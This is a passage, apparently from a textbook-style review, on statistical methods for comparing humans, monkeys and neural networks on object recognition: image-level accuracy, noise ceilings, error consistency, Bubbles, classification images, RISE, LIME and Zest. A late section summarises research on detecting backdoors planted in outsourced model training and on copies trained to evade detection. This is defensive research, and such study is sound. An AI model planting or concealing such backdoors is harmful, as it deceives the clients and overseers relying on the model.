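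Masking a photograph is also an intervention, but only on the input. It can distinguish a system that uses the bear's head from one that uses the river, which no number of intact photographs could do in the example. It could not distinguish the recurrent network of He and colleagues from its feed-forward twin. This limit matters particularly for vision because the part of the brain that recognises objects has many recurrent connections, and many of the networks researchers compare with it have none.

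## Measuring whether two systems succeed and fail on the same images

Researchers who show masked photographs to two systems see only the systems' choices, so they have to measure agreement from those choices. Overall accuracy is too coarse for this, because two systems that each get 80 of 100 photographs right may fail on the same 20 or on a completely different 20. Only the results for individual images distinguish these cases.

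### From choices to image-level accuracy

The task with the bear and the dog follows a design that Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) used in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. They tested 24 kinds of object, which makes 276 pairs, and chose the pair at random on each trial so that nobody could prepare by looking for particular features, such as stripes or wings. The image disappeared after 100 milliseconds, too soon for a second look, since an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to begin. Monkeys did the same task on a touchscreen and earned a drop of juice for each correct choice.

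The distractor is the wrong object on the choice screen. Image-level accuracy, called B.I1 in the papers, is the average of the right and wrong answers to one image over all its distractors.

A network outputs a probability for every object at once. Researchers take the two probabilities that matter for a given pair and rescale them to sum to one:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{object})}{p(\text{object}) + p(\text{distractor})}$$

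Suppose that for a photograph of an elephant a network gives 0.60 to elephant, 0.20 to bear and 0.025 to each of eight other objects. Against the bear it scores 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and against each of the others 0.60/0.625 = 0.96. The image-level accuracy is the average over the nine distractors:

$$\frac{0.75 + 8 \times 0.96}{9} \approx 0.94$$

If the network picked the more probable object, it would choose correctly against all nine distractors, and the image would score 1, like every other image whose correct label is the most probable. Using the probabilities instead shows how close the network came to choosing the bear.

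They also depend on the network's overall confidence, which is unrelated to the picture. Suppose a second photograph scores 0.93 against every distractor, so that it ranks just below the elephant. Doubling all the class scores from which the network computes its probabilities changes none of its labels, but the elephant's values become 0.90 and 0.998, averaging 0.987, while the second photograph rises to 0.994 and now ranks above it. Two networks that differ only in overall confidence can therefore rank the same images differently by difficulty.

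Rajalingham and colleagues used a related measure, d′ (d-prime):

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$Z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The hit rate is the accuracy just calculated, and the false-alarm rate is how often the system answers "elephant" when that is the wrong choice. With a hit rate of 0.94, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 gives a d′ of about 2.8, and a rate of 0.30 gives about 2.1. The measure corrects for a system's tendency to answer "elephant". All images of one object share a false-alarm rate, so d′ and plain accuracy rank those images identically, and the two rankings can differ only between images of different objects. Muzellec and colleagues use plain accuracy.

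### Correlation and the noise ceiling

Each system now has a list with one number per image, and the simplest measure of agreement is the correlation between the two lists. Correlation ignores how high the scores are overall. If a person scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on three images and a monkey scores 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, their scores correlate perfectly because they find the same images hard.

With people and monkeys, chance variation in their answers lowers the correlation. If the true accuracy on an image is 0.90 and the experimenter collects 36 answers (four for each of nine distractors), the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/36} = 0.05$. True accuracy may not vary by much more than that from image to image.

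To find out how much of a list is noise, researchers randomly split the trials for every image into two halves, compute a list from each half, and correlate the two. Muzellec and colleagues average this over 100 random splits. The result, the split-half reliability $r$, understates the reliability of the full data because each half contains only half the trials. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

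$$\text{corrected reliability} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.70 becomes 1.40/1.70, or about 0.82.

The noise ceiling is the square root of the product of the two systems' reliabilities. A network gives the same output every time, so its reliability is 1. If a network is compared with a group of people whose reliability is 0.82, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91$, and a measured correlation of 0.50 is corrected to 0.50/0.91 ≈ 0.55. If the same people are compared with monkeys whose reliability is 0.75, the ceiling drops to about 0.78. Rajalingham and colleagues also divide by the ceiling but skip the Spearman–Brown step, because they compute every correlation, including the one between systems, from half the trials.

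Reliability also depends on how much accuracy varies across the images. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10 across images and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability is $0.10^2/(0.10^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.80$. On a more uniform set, where true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability would be only 0.50 with the same observers and the same number of answers.

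The ceiling does not account for the small number of images in many experiments. Muzellec and colleagues held back 40 photographs for their tests on people. With 40 images, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.70, and collecting more answers to the same images does little to narrow it. With 240 images, the interval is 0.40 to 0.59.

### Counting shared errors

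Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with networks, works on single right or wrong answers. Two systems with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on a proportion

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

of the images. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, measures how far the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds this:

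$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Take accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 on 100 images, with made-up results:

| Outcome | Expected if errors are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 76 |
| Only the 0.90 system right | 18 | 14 |
| Only the 0.80 system right | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Agreement (both right or both wrong) | 74 | 82 |

Here $\kappa = (0.82 - 0.74)/(1 - 0.74) \approx 0.31$. The systems share three times as many errors as chance predicts, although they agree on only eight more images than expected by chance.

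A κ of 0 means the two systems' errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Systems with unequal accuracies can't reach 1. In the example, the weaker system must fail on at least ten images that the stronger one gets right, so the two can agree on at most 90 and κ can't exceed 0.62. If only one system makes errors, κ is 0 however many it makes. If neither makes any, κ is undefined.

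*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ by supposing that one system copies some of the other's results and answers independently the rest of the time. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the proportion copied. If their accuracies differ, the proportion depends on which system does the copying. The figures in the table fit either a weaker system that copies 44 per cent of the stronger one's results or a stronger system that copies 25 per cent of the weaker one's.

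Error consistency needs only one answer per image from each observer, but it includes all the noise in those answers. Guessing adds more noise, especially when observers have two choices instead of the 16 that Geirhos and colleagues offered.

Many other measures exist. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey 17 measures of functional similarity, meaning similarity in what networks do with their inputs rather than in their internal activity. They require very different kinds of access:

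| Measure | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | Overall scores | Answers and correct labels |
| Disagreement | Chosen labels | Answers |
| Cohen's kappa on labels | Chosen labels, corrected for chance | Answers |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities of all labels | Full probabilities |
| Saliency map similarity | Gradient maps | Gradients |
| Stitching | Performance after joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other | Internals of both networks |

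Only the first three are practical with a person. A behavioural comparison of explanations is meant to estimate something close to saliency map similarity without using gradients.

The kappa in this table also differs from error consistency. If one system calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a chair, Klabunde and colleagues count a disagreement, while error consistency counts an agreement because both answers are wrong. A two-choice trial that gives both systems the same distractor has only one wrong answer, so this difference disappears.

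### People, monkeys and networks

Rajalingham and colleagues collected about 927,000 trials from 1,472 people and 836,000 from five monkeys. Their pictures were computer-generated objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the object. When they compared the difficulty of whole objects, such as camels against zebras, networks matched people about as well as monkeys did. They then compared 240 individual images, subtracting the average for each object so that only differences between images of the same object remained. The noise-corrected correlation with the main group of people was 0.96 for a separate group of five people, 0.77 for the monkeys and 0.62 for Inception-v3, the best network. Inception-v3 therefore accounted for about 38 per cent (0.62 squared) of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

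Several attempts to improve the match between networks and people failed, including imitating the retina's uneven resolution and retraining on similar pictures. Networks with different architectures also differed from people on largely the same images. The match between monkeys and people has been found in another monkey species. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports image-by-image correlations with people of 0.73 for marmosets and 0.77 for macaques.

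Geirhos and colleagues used harder pictures, including 1,280 "cue conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the brain, also had a κ of 0.07 with people, but its κ with ResNet-50, which has no recurrent connections, was 0.71.

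The 0.62 from 2018 and the 0.07 from 2020 are on different scales. The 2018 figure is a noise-corrected correlation between pooled observers, and new participants scored 0.96 on it. The 2020 figure compares single observers without that correction, and people scored 0.33 against each other. The networks fell short of people in both studies, but by much more on the cue conflict images, which break the usual link between shape and texture.

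Whether more accurate networks are also more human-like depends partly on the kind of picture. Rajalingham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and image-level similarity to people across the architectures they tested. Muzellec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 across 11 networks. The most human-like of these, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.53 with people. Geirhos and colleagues found no such trend on cue conflict images or line drawings. One plausible reason is that the few ordinary pictures an accurate network gets wrong are hard for almost any system.

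For years, researchers ranked networks by error consistency without reporting how uncertain the scores were. Klein and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the trials with replacement thousands of times and recalculating κ each time. With 400 trials, a typical 95 per cent interval spans about 0.2, which is roughly the gap between people and networks in an influential 2021 comparison of 52 networks. For the invented example with a κ of 0.31, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.54 with 100 images and 0.23 to 0.38 with 1,000.

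The gap between people and networks remained after this reanalysis, but many differences between networks did not. In the 2021 comparison, every network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how brain-like networks are, any of the top ten could have ranked second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy near 75 per cent, because κ becomes unstable when a system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They point out that people's accuracies tend to be closer to each other's than to a network's, which by itself allows a higher κ between people.

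People and monkeys may also resemble different networks. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys sorted pictures most like networks trained on images alone did, while people sorted them more like networks trained to match images with language. If so, a network that models monkeys well may still be a poor model of people.

### Shared errors among language models

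The same statistics now matter for language models, because companies often use one model to check another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the rate is

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1 - e_1)\,e_2(1 - e_2)}$$

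The same identity holds in the invented example. Error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 would produce a shared error rate of 0.02 by chance. A correlation of one third adds 0.04, for a total of 0.06, or six shared errors per hundred images.

A lower correlation need not mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activations, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activations, that rate rose slightly. Two systems can share many errors just because both make many, so comparisons of strategy need the correction for chance.

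Knowing which wrong answer each system gives is more informative still. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more when both are wrong. Errors were also correlated in numerical forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), at an average of 0.77 between three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

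In the vision task, an observer's errors can depend on the wrong option offered, or distractor. An observer may fail on an elephant only when the distractor is a bear. Rajalingham and colleagues scored every combination of image and distractor separately. On this finer measure, Inception-v3 correlated with people at 0.53, compared with 0.75 for monkeys and 0.77 for other people.

### Images that are hard for everyone

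Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, because different steps can produce the same answers, as in the networks $f$ and $g$. Even then, similar errors are necessary only if the data can reveal a shared strategy. Two observers with the same strategy will have a κ near zero if all their errors are random slips of attention.

Two vision systems can also agree without sharing a strategy because some images are hard for almost any system. The photograph may be dark or blurred, or the animal may be small and half hidden behind a tree. Suppose this shared difficulty accounts for half of the variance in each system's image-level accuracies, and the other half is unrelated between the systems. Their accuracies will correlate at 0.50 even if one system looks at heads and the other at rivers. Correcting for noise raises the correlation but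 doesn't make it better evidence of a shared strategy.

Rajalingham and colleagues included a control that shows how much two systems can agree just because some objects are harder for both. A simple classifier working directly on raw pixel values correlated with people at 0.40 on which objects were hard, even though it is not a plausible model of human vision. A model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain reached 0.67. Subtracting each object's average, as they did for the image-level comparison, removes this source of agreement but leaves differences in difficulty between images of the same object, such as a clear photograph of a bear and a dark one.

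A researcher could also try to remove the effect of difficulty statistically. Suppose two systems correlate at 0.50 with each other, and each correlates at 0.70 with the average accuracy of a group of other networks. The partial correlation, which holds that average fixed, is $(0.50 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) \approx 0.02$, so nearly all the agreement disappears. But if the other networks use the same cues as the two systems, their average reflects those cues as well as difficulty, and the correction removes the similarity the researcher wanted to measure.

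Altering the images offers a better remedy. The researcher measures agreement on the original photographs, alters them in a way that should affect some strategies more than others, and checks how the agreement changes. Take the head and river systems again, and suppose that each mask leaves only one of the two cues visible:

| Photograph | Left visible by the mask | Head system, original | River system, original | Head system, masked | River system, masked |
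|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Head | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Clear | River | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Dark | Head | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Dark | River | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

On the original images, the two systems' results correlate perfectly, entirely because of the lighting. On the masked versions, the correlation is −0.77. If both systems had relied on the head, their accuracies on the masked images would have matched and the correlation would have stayed at 1.

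People's accuracy on individual photographs can also change markedly when the photographs are altered. Muzellec and colleagues cut the objects out of 40 photographs and showed them on plain grey. Average accuracy was still 0.93, but the image-level accuracies correlated at only 0.38 with those on the intact photographs. This change in which images were hard would not be visible from average accuracy alone. However, scores so close to perfect leave little room for images to differ, which can itself weaken a correlation.

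The baseline matters especially when a researcher chooses two systems because they already agree on intact photographs, as Muzellec and colleagues do before testing the systems on masked ones. A high correlation on the masked photographs may then be due to that existing agreement.

Comparing each system's loss of accuracy can still mislead, because the losses can correlate even when the systems share no cue. If the masks in the example hid both cues in every photograph, both systems would fall to an accuracy of 0.50. Each would lose 0.45 on the clear pictures and 0.20 on the dark ones, so their losses would correlate perfectly. A useful mask therefore has to leave accuracy between guessing and perfection. Random masks that hide the same number of pixels provide a further check, because they also make the pictures harder but do not target either system's cues.

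## Recovering importance maps from responses

Besides using random masks as a control, researchers can use them to find which parts of a photograph help an observer succeed at a task. They repeatedly hide random parts of the photograph and record when the observer still succeeds. The procedure is the same for a person and a network, so researchers can estimate an importance map for each from responses alone and then compare the two maps.

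### Bubbles

The psychologists Gosselin and Schyns published the best-known version of this idea, Bubbles, in 2001. On each trial, a plain field covers the photograph except for a few soft-edged round windows at random positions. Let $W_t(p)$ be the visibility of pixel $p$ on trial $t$, from 0 to 1. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, write the resulting map as

$$B(p) = \frac{\sum_{t\ \text{correct}} W_t(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } t} W_t(p)}$$

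This is the proportion of correct answers, with each trial weighted by how visible the pixel was. Suppose that a bear's head and the river behind it each appear on 30 per cent of trials, independently of each other. An observer scores 0.95 after seeing enough and guesses otherwise. The map then has these values:

| Observer | Head | River | Rest of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the head | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
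| Needs either cue | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Needs both cues | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Occlusion assigns no importance to a cue that has a substitute, whereas Bubbles highlights both cues for the observer who can use either. But Bubbles also highlights both cues for the observer who needs both. The two observers' Bubbles maps are identical once the researcher rescales them to the same mean and standard deviation.

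A group of people can produce this pattern too. If half of them rely on the head and half on the river, their pooled map has two equal peaks of 0.79 against a background of 0.64, although nobody uses both cues. Pooling is hard to avoid with photographs because people remember pictures they have seen.

Muzellec and colleagues mention the criticism that Bubbles samples features in isolation and so may miss interactions between them. In the example, the trials do contain the interaction. On trials that show only the head, the either-cue observer scores 0.95 and the both-cues observer scores 0.50. Averaging the trials into a map with one number per pixel removes this information.

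Muzellec and colleagues ran Bubbles on 40 photographs. They made 50 masks for each photograph, each with 20 round windows whose blur had a standard deviation of 20 pixels. They collected 18 answers to each masked picture, for a total of $40 \times 50 \times 18 = 36{,}000$ human trials. They then kept only the most useful regions of each photograph, at seven cut-offs from 5 to 50 per cent, and used about 10,000 more trials to test people on the resulting images.

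At the cut-off they report in detail, average accuracy was 0.83, and the image-level accuracies correlated at 0.56 with those on the intact photographs. The figure for objects cut out and shown on grey was 0.38. So the Bubbles regions preserved more of the pattern of easy and hard images, even though people made more mistakes on them. (The paper gives the proportion of pixels for this cut-off as 80 per cent. It also gives 91 per cent for the cut-out objects, which it describes as having very few pixels, so both figures may be the proportion hidden.)

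With 900 trials per photograph, showing 900 different masks once each gives a more precise map than showing the same 50 masks 18 times each. Suppose that average accuracy is 0.75, that the masks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.20, and that a given pixel is visible in 30 per cent of the masks. The standard error of that pixel's value in the map is then about 0.057 with 50 masks and 0.026 with 900, because the effects of where the other windows happened to fall average out over more masks.

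### Classification images

An older method leaves the whole picture visible and adds random noise to it. The observer decides which of two pictures, $X$ or $Y$, lies under the noise. The researcher sorts the noise fields by picture and answer, averages each group, and computes

$$C = (\bar N_{XX} + \bar N_{YX}) - (\bar N_{XY} + \bar N_{YY}),$$

where the first letter is the picture shown and the second is the answer. The result is the classification image. If the noise happens to brighten a spot that the observer associates with $X$, the observer answers $X$ slightly more often, so that spot comes out bright in the average.

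Murray and Gold worked out what each method recovers from a simple model observer. This observer multiplies every pixel of the noisy picture by a weight from a fixed template $T$, adds up the products along with some internal noise, and answers $X$ if the total reaches a criterion. On average, the two maps come out as

$$E[C] = kT, \qquad E[B] = u + v\; b * b * \big(T \cdot (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

Here $k$, $u$ and $v$ are constants, $I_X - I_Y$ is the difference between the two pictures, and each $b\,*$ blurs the result by the shape of one window. The classification image recovers the whole template, while Bubbles recovers a blurred version of the template multiplied by the difference between the pictures.

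Suppose the pictures have three pixels, the template is $(2, -1, 1)$, and the difference between the pictures is $(1, 1, 0)$. The classification image is proportional to $(2, -1, 1)$. Without the blur, the Bubbles map is proportional to $(2, -1, 0)$. It correctly shows that the first pixel helps and the second misleads, but it doesn't show that the third affects the observer's answers, because that pixel is the same in both pictures and can't help anyone answer correctly.

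Two blurs, each with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, equal one of about 28 pixels, which spreads a single point over a spot about 67 pixels wide at half its height. If the photographs measured 224 pixels across, a Bubbles map could resolve only about a dozen regions. Murray and Gold suspect that this blur is why Bubbles seems to need fewer trials, and that classification images made with equally coarse noise might need just as few.

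Some arithmetic supports them. For a model observer with no internal noise, whose answers depend only on the added noise, the expected correlation between a classification image of $d$ independent regions and the true template after $n$ trials is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi + d/n}}$$

Recovering an importance map with a correlation of 0.9 takes about 6.7 trials per region. That is about 1,300 trials for a photograph divided into 196 patches, and 336,000 if each of its 50,176 pixels varies separately. A real person needs more trials because of internal noise.

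### The dispute over Bubbles

Murray and Gold argue that classification images are generally preferable to Bubbles. If an observer fits the linear model, a researcher can calculate the Bubbles map from the classification image, but not the reverse. Nobody had worked out what a Bubbles map measures for an observer who doesn't fit the model.

Gosselin and Schyns proposed that Bubbles shows where the information an observer looks for overlaps with the information available in the picture. Murray and Gold show that this holds for linear observers, apart from the blur, but can fail for others. Suppose someone has to judge whether two lines are aligned, and one of the lines never moves. The fixed line alone carries no information about the answer, but it helps the person locate the other line, so it would appear in a Bubbles map.

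Gosselin and Schyns answered in their own paper, and Murray and Gold responded in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004). According to the reply, Gosselin and Schyns considered the linear model too simple to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. They also argued that Bubbles can recover the template in any interesting case if the researcher uses one-pixel windows, which remove the blur, and then divides the map by the difference between the pictures.

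In the three-pixel example, dividing $(2, -1, 0)$ by $(1, 1, 0)$ recovers the first two entries, but the third is zero divided by zero. A slight difference between the pictures there helps little. With a difference of 0.01, the third entry of the map would be 0.01, and dividing by that difference would turn a measurement error of 0.05 into an error of 5. Murray and Gold make both objections, and add that people are often influenced by places where the two pictures are the same, such as irrelevant landmarks and the surroundings of informative regions.

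Their more serious concern is that showing only fragments may change how people do the task. An observer who normally looks at the bear's head may use the river when a trial shows nothing else. The Bubbles map will then match the "needs either cue" row of the table, even though the observer doesn't use the river when the whole picture is visible.

Murray and Gold demonstrated such a change with a figure made of four discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inwards, people see a square whose edges seem to cross the gaps between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and observers have to say which. In a second, "fragmented" version, all the discs face the same way and no square appears.

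Earlier classification images had shown that all three observers in the original experiment, and five more in a later one, used the edges of a single disc when doing the fragmented version. Murray and Gold gave the task to three students, in sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials, with about 30 windows on a typical trial. All three students' Bubbles maps had peaks at two or three discs. The students apparently used whichever disc the windows revealed.

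In the version with the visible square, classification images showed that people used one or two whole sides of the square, including the empty gaps. One student's Bubbles map peaked at only one disc. None of the Bubbles maps could have shown the gaps, because revealing a blank area doesn't affect performance.

Gosselin and Schyns knew of the risk. In their original study of faces, people recognised pictures containing only the regions Bubbles picked out about as well as whole faces, and did much worse with the remaining regions. Murray and Gold reply that the pictures had equal total contrast, so the useful regions had higher contrast when shown alone. Equal accuracy would also be weak evidence that people used the same strategy, since an observer may use one feature of the whole face and a different one in each set of fragments.

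In their answer, Gosselin and Schyns reported new experiments in which people seemed to use similar strategies with windows and with added noise, and pointed out that objects often partly hide one another in everyday life. Murray and Gold responded that everyday objects hide large continuous areas, and that we don't usually recognise faces through 25 small holes. One of the new experiments used 400 to 700 very small windows, which leave some part of every feature visible and give people less reason to switch strategies.

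Murray and Gold have the stronger argument, because a single task is enough to show that Bubbles can change a strategy. Finding another task in which the strategy stays the same doesn't refute this. How often the change happens is a separate question. The fat–thin task is especially vulnerable to it because the discs are interchangeable and the illusory edges vanish when the figure is in pieces. Photographs of animals share at least the interchangeable parts, since a head, a tail or a background may each be enough to identify a bear.

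As a remedy, Murray and Gold suggest multiplying the picture by noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. This changes the contrast of each pixel slightly and leaves the whole picture visible. For a linear observer, it recovers the same information as Bubbles.

Murray later brought the two methods together in the generalised linear model, a standard statistical tool for relating yes-or-no outcomes to several measurements. In its simplest form,

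$$P(\text{answer } X) = \Phi\Big(c + \sum_i w_i N_i\Big), \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\Big(c + \sum_i \beta_i W_i\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion, reversing the $Z$ in the formula for d′. The weights $w_i$ form the classification image and the weights $\beta_i$ the Bubbles image. The two methods now differ only in whether the researcher adds noise or controls visibility, and in whether the model predicts the answer or its correctness.

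The same framework can represent interactions if the researcher adds a term for the product of two visibilities. In the bear example, $\Phi(0) = 0.50$ and $\Phi(1.645) = 0.95$. The either-cue observer has a weight of 1.645 on each cue and −1.645 on their product. The observer who needs both cues has a weight of zero on each cue and 1.645 on the product. The two observers' weights therefore differ, even though their maps looked identical. However, 196 patches make 19,110 pairs, and 900 trials per photograph are far too few to estimate that many terms without further assumptions.

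### RISE and LIME

Computer scientists arrived at much the same methods for networks. *RISE* (2018) multiplies an image by many random masks $M_k$, records the network's score for the class each time, and averages the masks in proportion to the scores:

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{E[M(p)]} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(p)$$

The software draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if we ignore the smoothing, a pixel's value is the average score over all masks that leave it visible. Bubbles computes the same average, using 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one instead of the score.

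A score carries more information than a right or wrong answer, but RISE still uses many masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests explanations of networks that look for manufacturing defects, and it runs RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. The study uses RISE as a control for methods that need access to the network's internals, because RISE does not need it.

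A researcher can give a person and a network the same test and correlate their importance maps. The person's map contains noise, so the researcher has to divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, as with image-level accuracies. Because each map has only a dozen or so separate regions, the correlation for a single photograph is unreliable, and the researcher has to average the correlations over many photographs.

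LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. ELI5's *LIME*, a page of software documentation, sets out the steps: make many altered versions of the example, get the network's output for each, and train an easily readable model to predict those outputs, with the most weight on versions close to the original. For images, the alterations usually hide patches of similar neighbouring pixels. If $z_{kj}$ is 1 when version $k$ shows patch $j$ and 0 when it hides it, LIME chooses the weights that minimise

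$$\sum_k \pi_k \Big(f(I_k) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_k$ is larger for versions closer to the intact image. The weights $w_j$ make up the map.

LIME can produce very different importance maps depending on how closely it concentrates on the intact image. Suppose one network outputs 1 if the head or the river is visible, and another outputs 1 only if both are. If, after weighting, each cue is visible in a proportion $p$ of the image versions, independently of the other, then each cue gets an importance of $1 - p$ in the first network and $p$ in the second. At $p = 0.5$, both cues get 0.5 in both networks, so the maps are the same. At $p = 0.9$, close to the intact image, each cue gets 0.1 in the first network and 0.9 in the second.

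So there is no single correct setting. A narrow focus on the intact picture approaches occlusion's result, while a broad one averages over pictures with large parts missing, as Bubbles does. Comparing two systems requires at least using the same setting for both. The result also depends on the random sample. *Glime* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes LIME as unstable from one random seed to the next and often a poor approximation to the network even near the original image.

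### Comparing two closed models with Zest

*A Zest of LIME* (2022), by Jia, Chen and colleagues, turns LIME into a measure of distance between two models whose internals are unknown. Comparing the weights inside the networks works only if their architectures match, and comparing predictions depends heavily on the choice of inputs. The method, called Zest, compares LIME explanations instead:

1. Choose a set of reference images.
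2. Run LIME on each image for each model, which gives two sets of patch weights.
3. Join each model's weights into one long list, $\mathbf{w}_A$ or $\mathbf{w}_B$.
4. Compute the cosine distance between the lists, $d = 1 - \dfrac{\mathbf{w}_A \cdot \mathbf{w}_B}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_A\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_B\rVert}$.

For one photograph of a bear by a river, a network that uses only the head has LIME weights of $(1, 0)$ and one that uses only the river has $(0, 1)$, so the cosine distance between them is 1. A network that can use either cue is 0.29 from each of them. Its distance from a network that needs both cues is zero whatever LIME's focus, because their weights differ only in overall size, which cosine distance ignores.

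*Bad Citrus*, by Severi, Pearce and Oprea (2022), reports that Zest by default uses 128 reference images and 1,000 altered versions of each, or 128,000 queries per model. They computed the distances between 13 networks trained on the same small photographs. For nine of the ten networks they list, the nearest network belonged to the same architectural family. When they instead measured distance as the largest single gap between weights, all three networks in one family had their nearest neighbours in another family.

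The raw distance has no natural scale, so *Zest-Model-Distance*, the software's documentation, recommends dividing it by the average distance between at least five pairs of separately trained models with the same settings. It treats a result below 1 as a sign that two models are related. That threshold is too generous, because if the distances between unrelated pairs are spread evenly around their average, half of those pairs fall below 1. A researcher should also look at how widely these distances vary.

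*A Zest of LIME* proposes two uses: detecting a stolen model, such as one that a competitor trained on the original's answers, and checking whether a model has forgotten data that its owner promised to delete. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, add a third use, detecting backdoors. A dishonest company that trains a model for a client may plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer whenever an input contains a hidden pattern. The client can have several companies repeat short stretches of the training and use a distance such as Zest to find the result that differs from the rest. In one test where half the companies were dishonest, the method identified 99.6 per cent of them.

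Detecting copies may not require comparing explanations. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, tested Zest against the very simple method of checking whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers as the original on images the original gets wrong. The table shows the proportion of copies that each method caught when it falsely accused at most 5 per cent of unrelated models.

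| How the copy came about | Zest | Shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy with some connections removed | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Copy retrained for a new task | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| New model trained on the original's probabilities | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| New model trained on the original's labels | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| The same, with training meant to avoid detection | 0.29 | 0.92 |

The comparison is unfair to Zest because each method had only 100 queries, and Godinot and colleagues say Zest requires 1,000 to 128,000. It still shows that shared errors are a strong sign of copying when queries are scarce. Copying is a much closer relationship than the one between a person and a network, so success at this task is weak evidence that Zest can measure similarity of strategy.

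*ModelGiF* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether distances between 17 networks trained on different visual tasks, such as estimating depth or finding edges, matched how well training on one task carried over to another. Zest's LIME-based distances had a rank correlation of 0.36 with this transfer performance. Three kinds of attribution map computed with access to the networks scored between 0.62 and 0.69, and ModelGiF's own gradient-based method scored about 0.83. The paper was promoting a rival to Zest, but the gap suggests that LIME's coarse patches lose a good deal of what finer maps contain.

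### Comparing counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a small change to an input that would change a system's answer, such as the extra income that would get a refused loan approved. Researchers use counterfactuals to check a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes in a summary that a surrogate can match the original's predictions without sharing its reasoning. The summary describes two checks, one measuring how far the two models' most important features overlap and the other comparing the counterfactuals each model yields for the same inputs.

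Counterfactuals have an advantage over gradients because they depend only on a system's choices. In an earlier example, two systems both answered "bear" exactly when $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ was positive, but their scores had different gradients. The nearest input to $(1, 1)$ at which either system's choice changes is $(½, ½)$, so their counterfactuals agree.

In principle, an experimenter could find a person's counterfactuals by gradually fading parts of a picture until the person's answer changes, but it is difficult to decide which changes to allow. The smallest change that alters a network's label is often invisible to people, so an unrestricted search would produce counterfactuals for the network that have no human equivalent. Limiting both systems to the same visible edits, such as fading one patch at a time, avoids this problem but makes the method similar to Bubbles and occlusion.

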